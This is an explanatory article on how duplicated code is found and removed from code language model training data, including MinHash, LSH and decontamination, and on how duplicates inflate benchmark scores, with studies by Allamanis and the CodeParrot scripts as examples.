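# Deduplication of training data in open code language models, and its effect on evaluation

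## How duplicated code is found and removed

Deduplication is the removal of repeated content from a dataset. For a code language model, the dataset is a large collection of source files, most of them from the hosting site GitHub. The model is a neural network that learns from these files to predict the next piece of a program's text, and it can then write programs from a description. Developers of open code models publish the model, and many also publish the training data or explain how they collected it, so outsiders can see how repetitive the raw data was and how the developers handled the duplicates.

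Removing duplicates from training data can raise some test scores and lower others. A model trained on fewer copies may get better at programming, and its scores then rise because its ability has improved. But if the test material is also in the training data, the model can score well by reproducing it, and the score overstates its ability. Removing those copies can therefore lower the score.

### Why public code repeats itself

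The best-known count comes from Lopes and colleagues (2017), in *DéjàVu*, who mapped 4.5 million GitHub projects in Java, C++, Python and JavaScript. The projects held 428 million source files, of which only 85 million were distinct. Four files in five were copies of another file in the collection. (The paper's abstract gives 70%, which does not fit its own counts.)

That figure leaves out forks, the most obvious source of copies. A fork is a copy of a whole repository, including its history, which any GitHub user can make with one click, often to propose a change to someone else's project. Lopes and colleagues started from a listing of 11.5 million projects, more than half of them forks, and skipped every fork, so the copying they measured happened in other ways.

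Duplication also varied a great deal by language. The table uses counts from Máj (2023), *Analyzing Large Code Repositories*, a dissertation by one of the study's authors that reprints the study in full. Each percentage is a share of all the files in that language.

| Language | Files | Distinct files | Distinct after ignoring comments, spacing and token order | Distinct and without a near-duplicate |
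|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 72.9 million | 60% | 56% | 30% |
| C++ | 61.6 million | 27% | 23% | 13% |
| Python | 31.6 million | 29% | 27% | 19% |
| JavaScript | 261.7 million | 6% | 5% | 3% |

For the last column, the team looked for pairs of files that share 80% of their tokens, which are roughly the words and symbols of a program. The drop between the last two columns shows why it is worth looking beyond identical files. After the team had reduced each set of identical files to one copy, between 32% (Python) and 46% (Java) of the remaining files still had a near-duplicate elsewhere in the collection.

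Much of the copying comes from vendoring, which means placing a library's source code in one's own repository instead of having a package manager fetch it at build time. JavaScript's package manager, npm, puts libraries in a folder called node_modules. Only 6% of the JavaScript projects had committed that folder to GitHub, yet those projects' libraries made up almost 70% of all the JavaScript files. Before 2015, npm officially advised developers to commit dependencies, as Adrian Colyer pointed out in a summary of *DéjàVu*. Máj reports that even after the team excluded the npm libraries, 89% of the JavaScript files were still duplicates.

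Templates and generated files account for much of the remaining duplication. The starter template of PhoneGap, a framework for mobile apps, appeared unchanged in 1,746 projects. One C++ homework skeleton had several dozen identical copies, apparently one for each student. When Lopes and colleagues inspected 20 random pairs of near-duplicate Python files, 17 were set-up code that the web framework Django generates automatically. The most common file was the empty file, with about 2.2 million copies in Python alone, but leaving out files of under 50 tokens barely changed the percentages.

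Including only popular projects in a dataset reduces duplication, especially in JavaScript, but does not replace a search for copies. Among the 10,000 projects with the most stars (GitHub's equivalent of a "like") in each language, duplicates still made up 9% of Java files, 28% of Python files, 41% of C++ files and 44% of JavaScript files.

### Exact duplicates and near-duplicates

An exact duplicate is a file whose content is identical to another's. Some developers strip whitespace or punctuation before comparing files, so that re-indenting a file does not hide the match. Finding exact duplicates takes little computation. A hash function turns each file into a short string of fixed length, and identical files always produce the same string, so a single pass through the collection with a table of the strings seen so far finds every repeat. The method misses copies that are not identical,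 because changing even one character produces a completely different string.

A near-duplicate is a file whose text overlaps another's above a set similarity threshold. A typical case is two releases of the same library file, such as the pair in the *DéjàVu* sample from versions 1.0.9 and 1.2.30 of the image library libpng. Near-deduplication groups such files and removes some or all of the extra copies.

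Comparing every pair of files in a large dataset takes too long. Leskovec (2025), in lecture slides for a Stanford data mining course, calculates that a million documents make about 5 × 10^11 pairs, which would take five days to compare at a million comparisons a second. The 85 million distinct files on the GitHub map would make about 3.6 × 10^15 pairs, and comparing them at the same speed would take more than a century.

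This problem first arose in web search. *Syntactic Clustering of the Web* (Broder et al., 1997) showed that a sketch of a few hundred bytes per page is enough to estimate how similar two pages are. Builders of code datasets later adopted this approach. *Large-scale Near-deduplication Behind BigCode* (Mou, 2023) describes the version used at BigCode, an open research project led by the companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow. The steps below follow that version, using two small Python functions in place of files.

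### Shingles and Jaccard similarity

Here is the first function:

```python
def mean(xs):
    total = sum(xs)
    return total / len(xs)
```

And here is the second, which differs only in its name:

```python
def average(xs):
    total = sum(xs)
    return total / len(xs)
```

The first step is to split each text into tokens. BigCode's code splits at every character that is not alphanumeric, which discards brackets, operators and layout. The first function becomes ten tokens: def, mean, xs, total, sum, xs, return, total, len, xs. The second function produces the same tokens, except with "average" in place of "mean".

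The next step lists the shingles, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. With n = 3, the first function has eight shingles, beginning with "def mean xs", "mean xs total" and "xs total sum". Later steps treat a file as the set of its shingles. The set doesn't record where or how often a shingle occurred, but each shingle preserves some of the token order.

Jaccard similarity is the number of shingles two files share, divided by the number found in either. Our functions share six shingles. The first has two others, both containing "mean", and the second has two others, both containing "average", so the similarity is 6/10, or 0.6.

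The result depends on n. With single tokens the same two functions have a similarity of 0.75, and with five-token shingles it falls to 0.5, because one changed word spoils every shingle that contains it. A threshold of 0.7 on its own therefore says little about how strict a search was. (In a file of several hundred lines, one renamed function would hardly move the number at all.)

### MinHash signatures

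Shingle sets are about as large as the files they come from, so comparing them directly takes about as much work as comparing the files. MinHash replaces each set with a short list of numbers, called a signature, and estimates the Jaccard similarity of two sets by comparing their signatures.

To see why this works, suppose we shuffle the ten different shingles in our two functions into a random order and record, for each function, whichever of its own shingles comes first. If the first of all ten is one of the six shared shingles, such as "sum xs return", we record the same shingle for both functions. If it is "def mean xs", which only the first function contains, we record that for the first function and a later shingle for the second, so the entries differ. Each of the ten shingles is equally likely to come first, and six of them are shared, so the chance that the entries match is 6/10.

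The same argument applies to any two files. Each shingle in their union is equally likely to be first after shuffling, and the files' entries agree exactly when that first shingle belongs to both. The probability that they agree is therefore the size of the overlap divided by the size of the union, which is the Jaccard similarity s.

A single shuffle shows only whether the minhashes of two sets match. In *Finding Similar Items II*, Schönhuth (2023) teaches students to compute several minhashes and estimate the sets' similarity as the fraction that match. With 256 shuffles and a true similarity of 0.6, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.03.

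In practice, a program imitates the shuffles with arithmetic. It hashes each shingle to a number h and treats the shingle with the smallest number in the file as the earliest. For each new shuffle, it transforms every h with a formula like (a × h + b) mod p, where p is a large prime and a and b differ between shuffles, and takes the smallest result. According to Mou, two of the early open code datasets, CodeParrot and The Stack, both used 256 of these smallest values per file.

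### Bands: finding candidates without comparing every pair

Signatures speed up each comparison, and locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) reduces the number of comparisons. It splits each signature into b bands of r values (rows) and sorts the files into a separate set of buckets for each band. Two files share a bucket only if they agree on all r values in that band. Files that share at least one bucket become candidate pairs, and the program compares only these pairs.

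The chance that a pair becomes a candidate follows from the MinHash result in four short steps, on the assumption that the shuffles are independent:

1. Two files agree on one value with probability s.
2. They agree on all r values of a given band with probability s^r.
3. They fail to match in that band with probability 1 − s^r, and in all b bands with probability (1 − s^r)^b.
4. They match in at least one band with probability 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

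A signature of 256 values has room for 25 bands of 10 rows, with six values left over. With b = 25 and r = 10 the formula gives:

| Jaccard similarity s | Probability that the pair becomes a candidate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.14 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | over 0.999 |

The curve is S-shaped and steepest near (1/b)^(1/r), here about 0.72. When people say that a deduplication run had "a threshold of 0.7", they mean this point. The chance of becoming a candidate rises gradually around the threshold, so a pair at exactly 0.7 is missed half the time, and one pair in fifty at 0.5 is wrongly flagged. Our two functions, at 0.6, would become candidates about one time in seven.

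Longer signatures make the curve steeper but require more computation. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) used 9,000 values per document, in 450 bands of 20. (Their paper swaps the two letters in the formula, so b is the length of a band.) With those settings, about 0.04% of pairs with a similarity of 0.5 are flagged as possible duplicates, compared with more than 99% of pairs with a similarity of 0.8.

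### From pairs to groups, and from groups to a smaller corpus

The next step is either to compute the actual similarity of each candidate pair and discard the false matches, or to accept every candidate as a duplicate. Checking is practical at this stage because so few pairs remain. Lee and colleagues counted a pair as a match only if the two texts were also more than 80% alike by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. BigCode checked candidates at first but later moved towards accepting them all, which saves time but removes some files that aren't duplicates.

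The program then joins the surviving pairs into duplicate groups. Two files belong to the same group if they match directly or are linked by a chain of matching files.

Groups built this way can contain files that are not much alike, because approximate duplication is not transitive. A post on the software blog Made of Bugs explains that A may match B, and B may match C, while the similarity of A and C falls below the threshold. Suppose someone makes the second function, "average", safe for empty lists by ending it with "return total / len(xs) if xs else 0". This third version has a similarity of 0.67 to "average" but only 0.43 to "mean". At a threshold of 0.6, the third version does not match "mean", but the two end up in the same group because both match "average".

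The last step applies the keep rule, which determines which files in a group stay in the corpus. The usual rule keeps one file and deletes the others. If it keeps "mean" in our example, the corpus loses the only version that handles an empty list. Some repetition in training may do no harm, so whether to keep a few copies is a separate question.

Finding and removing duplicates costs little compared with training a model. Mou reports processing 1.4 terabytes in just under four hours on rented machines that cost $15 an hour.

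### What removing copies did for models of ordinary text

Lee and colleagues ran one of the early careful tests of how deduplication affects a language model. They used English text, not code, but their design separates the two effects on evaluation unusually well.

They searched four standard datasets in two ways. The first applied the MinHash procedure above to whole documents. The second looked for any passage of 50 or more tokens that occurred word for word in more than one place, using a suffix array, a sorted list of every position in the text that puts repeated passages next to each other. MinHash marked 3% of the training documents as near-duplicates in C4, a large collection of web pages, and almost 14% in RealNews, a collection of news articles. The builders of both datasets had already tried to remove duplicates with simpler methods, but one 61-word passage about wedding designs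 still appeared 61,036 times in C4's training data and 61 times in its validation data, which researchers hold back for testing.

The team then trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on three versions of C4: the original, one without near-duplicate documents, and one without repeated passages. They generated text from each model without a prompt and measured the share of the output that belonged to 50-token stretches copied from the training data. After one pass through the data, the share was 1.9% for the original, 0.19% without near-duplicates, and 0.14% without repeated passages.

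The researchers measured quality by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. On two outside collections, the models trained on near-deduplicated text had the lowest perplexity, by a modest margin, though they had processed less text. But on documents in C4's own validation data that had a near-duplicate in the original training data, the models trained on deduplicated text did worse than the model trained on everything, because that model had already been trained on near-copies of those documents.

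Overlap between training and validation data also distorted published results. Transformer-XL, an earlier model from other researchers, had a perplexity of 21.8 on its official validation set. Lee and colleagues split that set in two and found a perplexity of 10.1 on the sentences with a near-duplicate in the training data and 23.6 on the rest, so the official figure overstated how well the model handles new text.

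The study is a limited guide to code because it did not cover benchmark tasks or the possible drawbacks of deduplication. Repetition in code also has different causes. A vendored library is a deliberate and often useful copy, whereas many of the near-duplicates in C4 were machine-written pages that differed only in a place name or a date.

### Three operations under one name

Papers on code models use "deduplication" for three different operations, and a result about one of them says little about the others.

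Removing copies within the training set changes what the model learns from but not the test. If scores rise afterwards, and the test has no overlap with the training data, the model has improved.

Researchers also remove copies that the training and test sets share. When they split one collection of files into training and test sets, a library file with hundreds of copies will almost certainly land in both. Allamanis (2018) argued in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication* that this sharing makes evaluations of code models overestimate performance. Researchers can fix this by deleting the shared copies from one of the sets. Lee and colleagues deleted them from the training set and kept those in the test or validation set. The model's score usually drops after this, but the lower score is more accurate.

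The third is decontamination, the removal of training files that contain benchmark problems or their solutions. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems written separately from any training corpus. Overlap arises when people later post the problems and answers online and the next crawl collects them.

Near-deduplication does not remove benchmark answers from a corpus, because it compares training files only with one another. A file containing the answers has no match if it occurs only once, and if it occurs ten times, the procedure still keeps one copy. Adding the benchmark to the comparison would not help much, because Jaccard similarity measures overlap between whole files. A solution of 60 shingles inside a file of 1,000 gives a similarity of at most 0.06.

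Decontamination searches training documents for fragments of test examples. Lee and colleagues report that for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, OpenAI filtered out training documents that shared any run of 13 words with a test example. According to Mou, the BigCode project had to retrain its code models after HumanEval, the benchmark it was using, turned up in a GitHub repository.

### HumanEval, MBPP and pass@k

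Nearly every experiment on deduplicating code uses two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems). HumanEval, which OpenAI researchers published in 2021, has 164 hand-written Python problems. For each one, the model is given the first line of a function and a short description of what it should do, and writes the body. MBPP, which Google researchers published the same year, has 974 short tasks for beginners, each with a one- or two-sentence description and three tests. On both benchmarks, a program counts as correct only if it passes all the tests for its problem.

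Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The usual score, pass@k, is the estimated chance that at least one of k generated programs passes a problem's tests. To estimate it, researchers generate a larger number of programs, n, and count the c programs that pass. The chance that k programs drawn from the n include at least one good one is

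pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The benchmark score is the average over all problems. If 4 of 20 programs pass, pass@1 is 0.20 and pass@10 is 0.96, so two scores are comparable only at the same k.

The leading models now solve nearly all of both benchmarks, so the scores barely distinguish them. The benchmarks remain useful for comparing small training runs, where scores leave room for improvement. When Kocetkov, Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2022) introduced The Stack, a public dataset of permissively licensed code, they trained models of only 350 million parameters on different versions of the data and compared them on benchmarks of this type. Researchers can afford to train a model this small several times, changing only the data between runs.

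Leaks and chance also distort the results of small runs the most. Each HumanEval problem is worth 0.6 percentage points, so a training file with the answers to ten of them could raise pass@1 by as much as six points without any gain in skill. For a small model, that may be more than the whole effect of cleaning the data.

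## Allamanis (2019): scores inflated by copies shared between training and test sets

In the 2010s, researchers who trained models on code usually split a dataset at random, trained on one part and tested on the other. The models were small, and each learned a single task, such as completing code or naming variables. Allamanis, a researcher at Microsoft, was the first to measure how much duplicate files distort the scores from such tests, in a paper that circulated in 2018 and appeared at a conference in 2019.

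Allamanis credits Patrick Fernandes with first noticing how serious the problem was. *Structured Neural Summarization* (2018) records one case, in a dataset of Python functions and their documentation: 15.3% of the test samples had exactly the same documentation as a training sample. (Allamanis also thanks an anonymous reviewer of another paper, who had insisted that duplication was not an important issue in existing datasets.)

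### How a random split separates copies

A random split often puts copies of the same file in both the training and test sets, even when the file has few copies. Suppose 60% of the files go into the training set and 40% into the test set. If a test file has one copy elsewhere in the collection, that copy has a 60% chance of being in the training set. If it has three, the chance that at least one is in the training set rises to 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%.

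Allamanis distinguishes duplicates by where they land:

- In-train duplicates are copies within the training set. They give some files extra weight while the model learns.
- In-test duplicates are copies within the test set. They make some files count several times in the score.
- Cross-set duplicates are files with copies in both sets. A model can do well on them from memory.

Suppose a model predicts 40% of tokens correctly in new files and 90% in files copied from its training set. If copies make up 30% of the test set, its reported accuracy is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 90% = 55%. Someone who uses the model only on new code will see 40% accuracy.

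The paper expresses the bias as a similar weighted average:

measured score = (1 − d) × f + d × β

Here d is the share of files that are surplus copies, meaning all but one file in each duplicate group. f is the unbiased score, which counts each distinct file once, and β is the average score on the surplus copies. As d grows, the measured score moves away from f and toward β.

### Duplicates in ten research datasets

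Allamanis's detection tool compares only the identifiers (the names of variables, functions and so on) and literals (numbers and strings written into the code) in each file. Two files count as near-duplicates if their Jaccard similarity is above 0.8 when each distinct token is counted once and above 0.7 when repeated tokens are counted separately. The tool ignores token order, so it needs no shingles, and it skips files with fewer than 20 identifiers.

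The tool also compares every pair of files, without MinHash or LSH. This was feasible because the datasets were small. Comparing 112,000 JavaScript files took five hours on a 16-core machine. Allamanis inspected 200 random matches from two datasets and judged all of them correct, but this check could not measure how many copies the tool missed.

The table shows seven of the ten datasets. The last column is the expected share of test files with a copy in the training set, after a random 60/40 split.

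| Dataset | Files or functions | Surplus copies | Test files with a copy in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concode (Java functions) | 229,000 | 68.7% | 77.8% |
| Python docstrings v2 (functions) | 195,000 | 31.5% | 37.4% |
| Java GitHub Corpus | 1.85 million | 24.8% | 29.6% |
| JavaScript-150k | 112,000 | 20.7% | 24.1% |
| Java-Large | 1.86 million | 20.2% | 24.1% |
| Python-150k | 126,000 | 6.6% | 8.0% |
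| Java-Small | 80,000 | 4.7% | 5.7% |

These rates are well below those Lopes and colleagues found across GitHub, because the datasets were smaller and their builders had already removed many exact duplicates. ETH Zurich had removed duplicate files and forks from JavaScript-150k before publishing it. Most of the remaining near-duplicates in that dataset were different versions of the same file, or configuration files that differed mainly in their values.

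Assigning each project entirely to either the training or the test set cut the share of Java-Large test files with a copy in training from 24.1% to 8.9%. LeClair and McMillan (2019), in *Recommendations for Datasets for Source Code Summarization*, measured how splitting by project affects scores. They trained a standard model to describe Java functions and scored it with BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how closely generated text matches a human-written reference. The average was 23.0 when they split by function and 17.4 when they split by project. Some of that gap comes from vocabulary and habits that a project's files share, so copying does not explain all of it.

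### The autocompletion experiment

For the main experiment, Allamanis trained a simple neural network on JavaScript-150k to predict the next token from the few tokens before it. The network's vocabulary was limited to the 10,000 most common tokens, each represented by 128 numbers. Allamanis used half of the files for training, a tenth for validation and the rest for testing, and averaged the results over five random splits.

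Allamanis left duplicates in the training data, as was usual at the time, and scored the model on two versions of the test set. One included files with near-duplicates in the training data, and the other had no duplicates. Both scores were for the same model, so the difference between them came from the test files.

Removing the shared copies lowered accuracy from 55.1% to 49.1% over all tokens and from 17.7% to 8.6% on identifiers alone. Perplexity worsened from 7.5 to 9.4.

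According to the paper's abstract, duplication can inflate results by "up to 100%". This figure comes from the identifier scores, where the biased 17.7% is about twice the unbiased 8.6%, a difference of 9.1 percentage points. Elsewhere the paper describes the same gap as performance "up to 50% worse", because 8.6 is about half of 17.7. The 100% figure is the worst case in the study, and overall accuracy was inflated by only 12%.

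Duplication inflates scores most for identifiers because many of them are rare. Brackets and keywords follow patterns that a model can learn from any file, but an unusual variable name may occur only in one file and its copies.

### Which models and tasks changed most

Allamanis repeated the comparison with four existing systems. The percentages in the last column are relative to the score with copies.

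| Task and model | Score with shared copies | Score without them | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming variables (JsNice), accuracy | 55.0 | 34.4 | 37% |
| Completing string literals (PHOG), accuracy | 43.9 | 25.6 | 42% |
| Completing identifiers (PHOG), accuracy | 61.4 | 48.9 | 20% |
| Predicting the type of the next code element (PHOG), accuracy | 75.7 | 71.8 | 5% |
| Naming functions (code2vec), F1 | 51.0 | 44.7 | 12% |
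| Writing documentation (a translation model), BLEU | 13.9 | 12.3 | 11% |

The duplication rate alone does not predict how far a model's score will fall when copies are removed. JavaScript-150k and Java-Large have almost the same share of copies, but JsNice's score fell three times as much on the first as code2vec's did on the second.

Duplicates can also make a comparison between models unfair. When Allamanis enlarged the autocompletion network, the gap between its biased and unbiased scores widened, apparently because it could memorise more copies. *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* (2021) tested five models that describe Java functions and found that removing copies from the test set, with the training set unchanged, lowered their scores by 10 to 19 points on one common version of BLEU. The ranking also depended on the share of copies. CodeNN beat Astattgru on a test set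 without copies but lost its lead once copies were added.

A larger model can be less vulnerable than a smaller one, though. Soltaniani and Ghafari (2026), in *From Data Leak to Secret Misses*, used Allamanis's thresholds to study models that detect passwords and keys left in code. They measured performance with a correlation coefficient for which 1 is perfect. A random forest, a much simpler model, fell from 0.89 on the original data to 0.65 when the test samples had no duplicates. GraphCodeBERT, a neural network already trained on millions of functions, fell only from 0.97 to 0.90. The training data also differed between those runs, so the change in test set does not fully explain the drops.

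### Did duplicates make the models worse?

Allamanis also trained and tested the models on data without duplicates, and writes that training with duplicates "almost always" gave worse results, but the results are more mixed. Without duplicates in training, code2vec improved from 44.7 to 46.0, but JsNice fell from 34.4 to 29.4 and PHOG's accuracy on string literals fell by about one point. The autocompletion network's overall accuracy hardly changed.

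Allamanis cautions that this comparison cannot separate the harm from duplicates from the benefit of more data. The study therefore provides strong evidence that shared copies inflate scores, but only weak evidence that removing them makes a model better.

### When the test set should contain copies

Allamanis first recommends asking what code a tool will be used on, and removing duplicates if users will rarely give it copies. The paper also recommends splitting the data by project where possible, and comparing results against a method that just looks up the most similar training example. If the lookup does surprisingly well, the dataset probably contains copies. Researchers who don't want to delete duplicates can give each file in a group of c copies a weight of 1/c, both in training and in scoring.

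Allamanis argues that copies do not belong in the test set for an autocompletion tool, because a programmer who wants an existing file will paste it in rather than type it out, so the tool only has to help with new code. That seems right for whole files, but the paper offers no data on what programmers do.

*All You Need Is Logs* (2022) summarises a study by Hellendoorn and colleagues of 15,000 real completions by 66 developers. Some leading methods did much worse on these than on artificial tests, and the developers spent most of their time on rare tokens, where the models were weakest. The summary does not attribute this to duplicates, but rare tokens are also where Allamanis found the most inflation.

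Smaller pieces of code do recur in everyday work. *Ammonia* (2020) cites a study of 12 Java projects in which existing code was enough to rebuild 43% of a change on average. Allamanis's definition of a duplicate excludes such fragments. A tool inside an editor may also legitimately learn from the project it serves. LeClair and McMillan accept this if the training code is older than the test code. For example, a tool tested at revision 75 should be trained only on revisions 1 to 74.

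The clearest exceptions involve code that someone has made hard to read. JsNice can restore meaningful names to JavaScript whose names have been shortened or scrambled. Its developers told Allamanis that people often submit bundles containing various versions of common libraries, and Allamanis agreed that the model should train on duplicates for this use.

*DIRE* (2019), which Allamanis co-wrote, takes the same view of decompiled programs. A decompiler turns a compiled program back into something like source code, but usually can't recover the variable names. DIRE predicts them, and it got 85.5% right in functions whose bodies also appeared in the training data and 35.3% in all others. The overall score was 74.3%, which implies that about 78% of the names tested were in copied functions. That score is a fair guide for someone whose programs contain that much familiar library code, but 35.3%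 is a better guide for someone studying mostly new code.

### The 2023 study of decompiled programs

Al-Kaswan, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Source Code Pre-Trained Language Models to Summarise Decompiled Binaries*, faced the same choice and reported scores both ways. Their model, BinT5, writes a one-sentence description of a decompiled function. They built it by further training CodeT5, which has 220 million parameters and is small by current standards. They assigned whole projects to either training or testing and used a version of Allamanis's tool to find near-duplicates. Keeping one random function from each duplicate group reduced the main dataset from 214,587 functions to 79,673.

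| Input to the model | BLEU with duplicates | BLEU after near-deduplication |
|---|---|---|
| Original C source | 60.8 | 45.9 |
| Decompiled code | 58.8 | 42.5 |
| Decompiled code with names replaced by placeholders | 44.2 | 25.4 |

The share of decompiled code descriptions that exactly matched the reference also fell, from 49% to 28%. So copies had raised the scores considerably, even though the data was split by project.

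Unlike Allamanis's main comparison, this one also changed the training data, because the team retrained BinT5 after removing duplicates. The smaller training set probably explains little of the drop, since BinT5 did nearly as well when trained on a half or a quarter of its examples.

The lower scores may still overstate performance on new code. Al-Kaswan and colleagues inspected 25 of the best descriptions from the near-deduplicated test set of decompiled code, and all 25 functions had a counterpart in the training set with a similar description. The function names were often similar too, but the code differed enough that the deduplication tool missed the match.

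The team nevertheless treated the scores with duplicates as the main result, because many of the copies came from libraries that developers package with their programs, such as the database SQLite, and a reverse engineer has to understand that code too. But all the data came from open-source projects, while reverse engineers mostly need help with closed programs. The team did not measure how much familiar library code those contain.

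CodeT5's training data also included a collection of C code that its developers never published, so Al-Kaswan and colleagues could not check whether it overlapped with their test set. They thought any overlap had only a small effect, because two other base models scored only about 3 and 5 points lower in initial experiments.

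## CodeParrot: from exact matching to near-duplicate matching

CodeParrot, a pair of Python models from the company Hugging Face, started from more than 20 million files, while the largest dataset that Allamanis checked had fewer than two million. Leandro von Werra built them in 2021 as a worked example for a textbook on language models, so Hugging Face published the data and the scripts as well as the models. The scripts show how duplicates were handled, first with exact matching and, from June 2022, with an optional near-deduplication step.

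### How the first version removed copies

The raw data came from a copy of GitHub that Google hosts on its database service BigQuery. Von Werra's original guide to the project, Hugging Face's *Add CodeParrot codebase*, describes collecting every Python file under one megabyte, which gave 180 GB of code.

The cleaning script hashes each file's full text, spaces included, and keeps only the first file with each hash.

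The script also drops files that are unlikely to be useful code: those with a line of more than 1,000 characters, an average line length above 100, few letters and digits, or a note near the top that a program generated them. Hugging Face took these rules, and the removal of exact duplicates, from OpenAI's paper on its code model Codex.

Together, the steps removed 70% of the data in about three hours on a 16-core machine. According to the Hugging Face dataset card, about 50 GB remained, in 5,361,373 files.

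Exact duplicates therefore made up at most about 70% of the raw data. The script prints their share separately, but the guide gives only the combined figure. Exact duplicates probably accounted for most of that figure, since Lopes and colleagues had found that 71% of Python files on GitHub were copies of another file.

The keep rule ignores a file's origin. For example, the raw data lists 593 copies of cp1250.py, a character-encoding module from Python's standard library, and the rule kept one from a third-party Linux development kit. The dataset labels this copy GPL 2.0, apparently the licence of that repository, although Python has its own licence. The label doesn't affect what a model learns from the text, but it matters to anyone selecting files by licence.

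Hugging Face originally built the tokenizer, which splits code into the pieces that the model reads, from the uncleaned data, which still contained all the duplicates.

### The HumanEval scores

Hugging Face trained a model with 110 million parameters and another with 1.5 billion. The larger one had a second round of training after its first release, which produced version 1.1. The table combines the scores in the guide with those on the model card, Hugging Face's *CodeParrot*. GPT-Neo is a general-purpose model from the research group EleutherAI. (The guide lists it with 1.5 billion parameters, but the correct figure is 1.3 billion.)

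| Model | Parameters | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeParrot, small | 110 million | 3.8% | 6.6% | 12.8% |
| CodeParrot 1.0 | 1.5 billion | 3.6% | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| CodeParrot 1.1 | 1.5 billion | 4.0% | 8.7% | 17.9% |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | 4.8% | 7.5% | 16.3% |
| Codex | 85 million | 8.2% | 12.8% | 22.4% |
| Codex | 300 million | 13.2% | 20.4% | 36.3% |
| Codex | 12 billion | 28.8% | 46.8% | 72.3% |

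These scores were low even for 2021. A Codex model with 300 million parameters solved more than three times as many problems on the first attempt as CodeParrot 1.1, which was five times its size. Deduplication is unlikely to explain the gap, because Hugging Face had copied OpenAI's cleaning rules. The company explained the gap by saying that both CodeParrot models needed longer training.

The scripts contain no decontamination step, so some HumanEval problems may have been in the training data. But a leak cannot have added much to the score, because a pass@1 of 4% amounts to six or seven of the 164 problems.

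The large model trained on about 26 billion tokens in the first round and 15 billion in the second. At Hugging Face's average of 3.6 characters per token, the cleaned dataset holds about 14 billion tokens, so the model would have trained on each remaining file about twice in the first round and once more in the second. The same amount of first-round training on the raw data would have covered only half the collection, but it would have repeated a file with 600 copies about 300 times.

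### What other developers counted as identical

Most developers of code models at the time removed only exact duplicates, but they defined exact duplicates differently. *SantaCoder* (Ben Allal, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists the deduplication methods used for seven models, including CodeParrot.

Salesforce's CodeGen and Carnegie Mellon's PolyCoder matched files by hash, as CodeParrot did in 2021. DeepMind's AlphaCode ignored whitespace when comparing files. Meta's InCoder compared only the sequence of alphanumeric tokens, so it also ignored punctuation and operators. For Codex, the list gives only OpenAI's phrase "unique python files", which doesn't define "unique". Google's PaLM-Coder was the only model besides CodeParrot to use near-deduplication, which it based on edit distance.

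To see what each rule misses, take a file that contains the function from the first section:

```python
def mean(xs):
    total = sum(xs)
    return total / len(xs)
```

Suppose four people copy the file and each makes one change. For the last change, the file also contains a second, unrelated function of about the same length. The list gives no threshold for PaLM-Coder, so the final column uses an assumed 80% similarity, as in the study by Lee and colleagues.

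| Change to the copy | Hash of the file (CodeGen, PolyCoder) | Whitespace ignored (AlphaCode) | Alphanumeric tokens only (InCoder) | Edit distance (PaLM-Coder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indents of two spaces, not four | missed | found | found | found |
| "/" becomes "//" | missed | missed | found | found |
| "mean" becomes "average" | missed | missed | missed | found |
| The two functions swap places | missed | missed | missed | missed |

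Edit distance finds the renamed copy because it differs from the original by five character edits in about 60 characters. Swapping the order of the functions changes none of the words in the code, but turning one file into the other would take dozens of edits.

A looser rule also deletes files that aren't copies. In Python, "//" rounds division results down, so the second copy in the table gives different answers from the original. InCoder's rule would still discard one of them. Ignoring whitespace has a similar risk because Python uses indentation to mark which lines belong to a loop. If someone moves a "return" line into the loop above it, the loop may stop after one step, but the text without whitespace stays the same.

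InCoder's method would also have removed a few unique files by mistake. According to *Large-scale Near-deduplication Behind BigCode*, InCoder's developers stored the hashes in a Bloom filter, a compact record of what a program has already processed. Checking a hash against the filter always finds a match if the hash is stored, but occasionally finds one when it isn't.

Hugging Face later loosened CodeParrot's exact matching as well. Its revised guide, also titled *CodeParrot*, describes removing whitespace from each file before hashing it, the same rule AlphaCode uses.

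### Near-deduplication in 2022

Hugging Face's *[CodeParrot] Near-deduplication with jaccard similarity*, a code change, added near-duplicate matching. This step runs after the exact matching and the filters, and only if the user switches it on.

The program splits each file at every character that isn't a letter, digit or underscore. It then treats the file as a set of single tokens, which amounts to using shingles of length one. Two files count as near-duplicates if their Jaccard similarity is at least 0.85. (The BigCode post lists the threshold as 0.8, but the code has 0.85 and so does the SantaCoder paper.)

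Comparing files as sets of single tokens ignores order and repetition. If two functions swap places, the set stays the same, so the program finds the copy that all four rules in the table miss. Hugging Face's test of the code uses one file with the letter "a" repeated 20 times and another with it repeated 30 times, and the program must treat them as duplicates to pass.

The renamed copy of our short function would survive, however, because its single-token similarity to the original is only 0.75.

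The program finds and thins out duplicates in four steps:

1. It computes a MinHash signature of 256 values for each file. Files with fewer than ten tokens skip the process and stay in the dataset.
2. It adds the signatures one at a time to an LSH index and looks up likely matches among the files already there.
3. If one of those matches is the base of an existing group, the new file joins that group. If not, the first match becomes the base of a new group.
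4. Within each group, it computes the true Jaccard similarities and keeps a few representatives, which the code calls "extremes".

In the last step, the program goes through the group and keeps a file only if it is less than 0.85 similar to every file kept so far. Suppose a group has a base file A and three others, B, C and D. B has a true similarity of 0.91 to A, so the program removes it. C has a similarity of 0.78 to A, so the program keeps it. D has a similarity of 0.80 to A but 0.93 to C, so the program removes it too, leaving A and C.

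This is more cautious than keeping one file per group, because every deleted file has a close match among the group's representatives. It also keeps files that were matched by mistake. C joined the group only because the signatures overestimated its similarity to A, so the check on the real text restores it. This check is important for CodeParrot because matching on single tokens flags many files that are not very alike.

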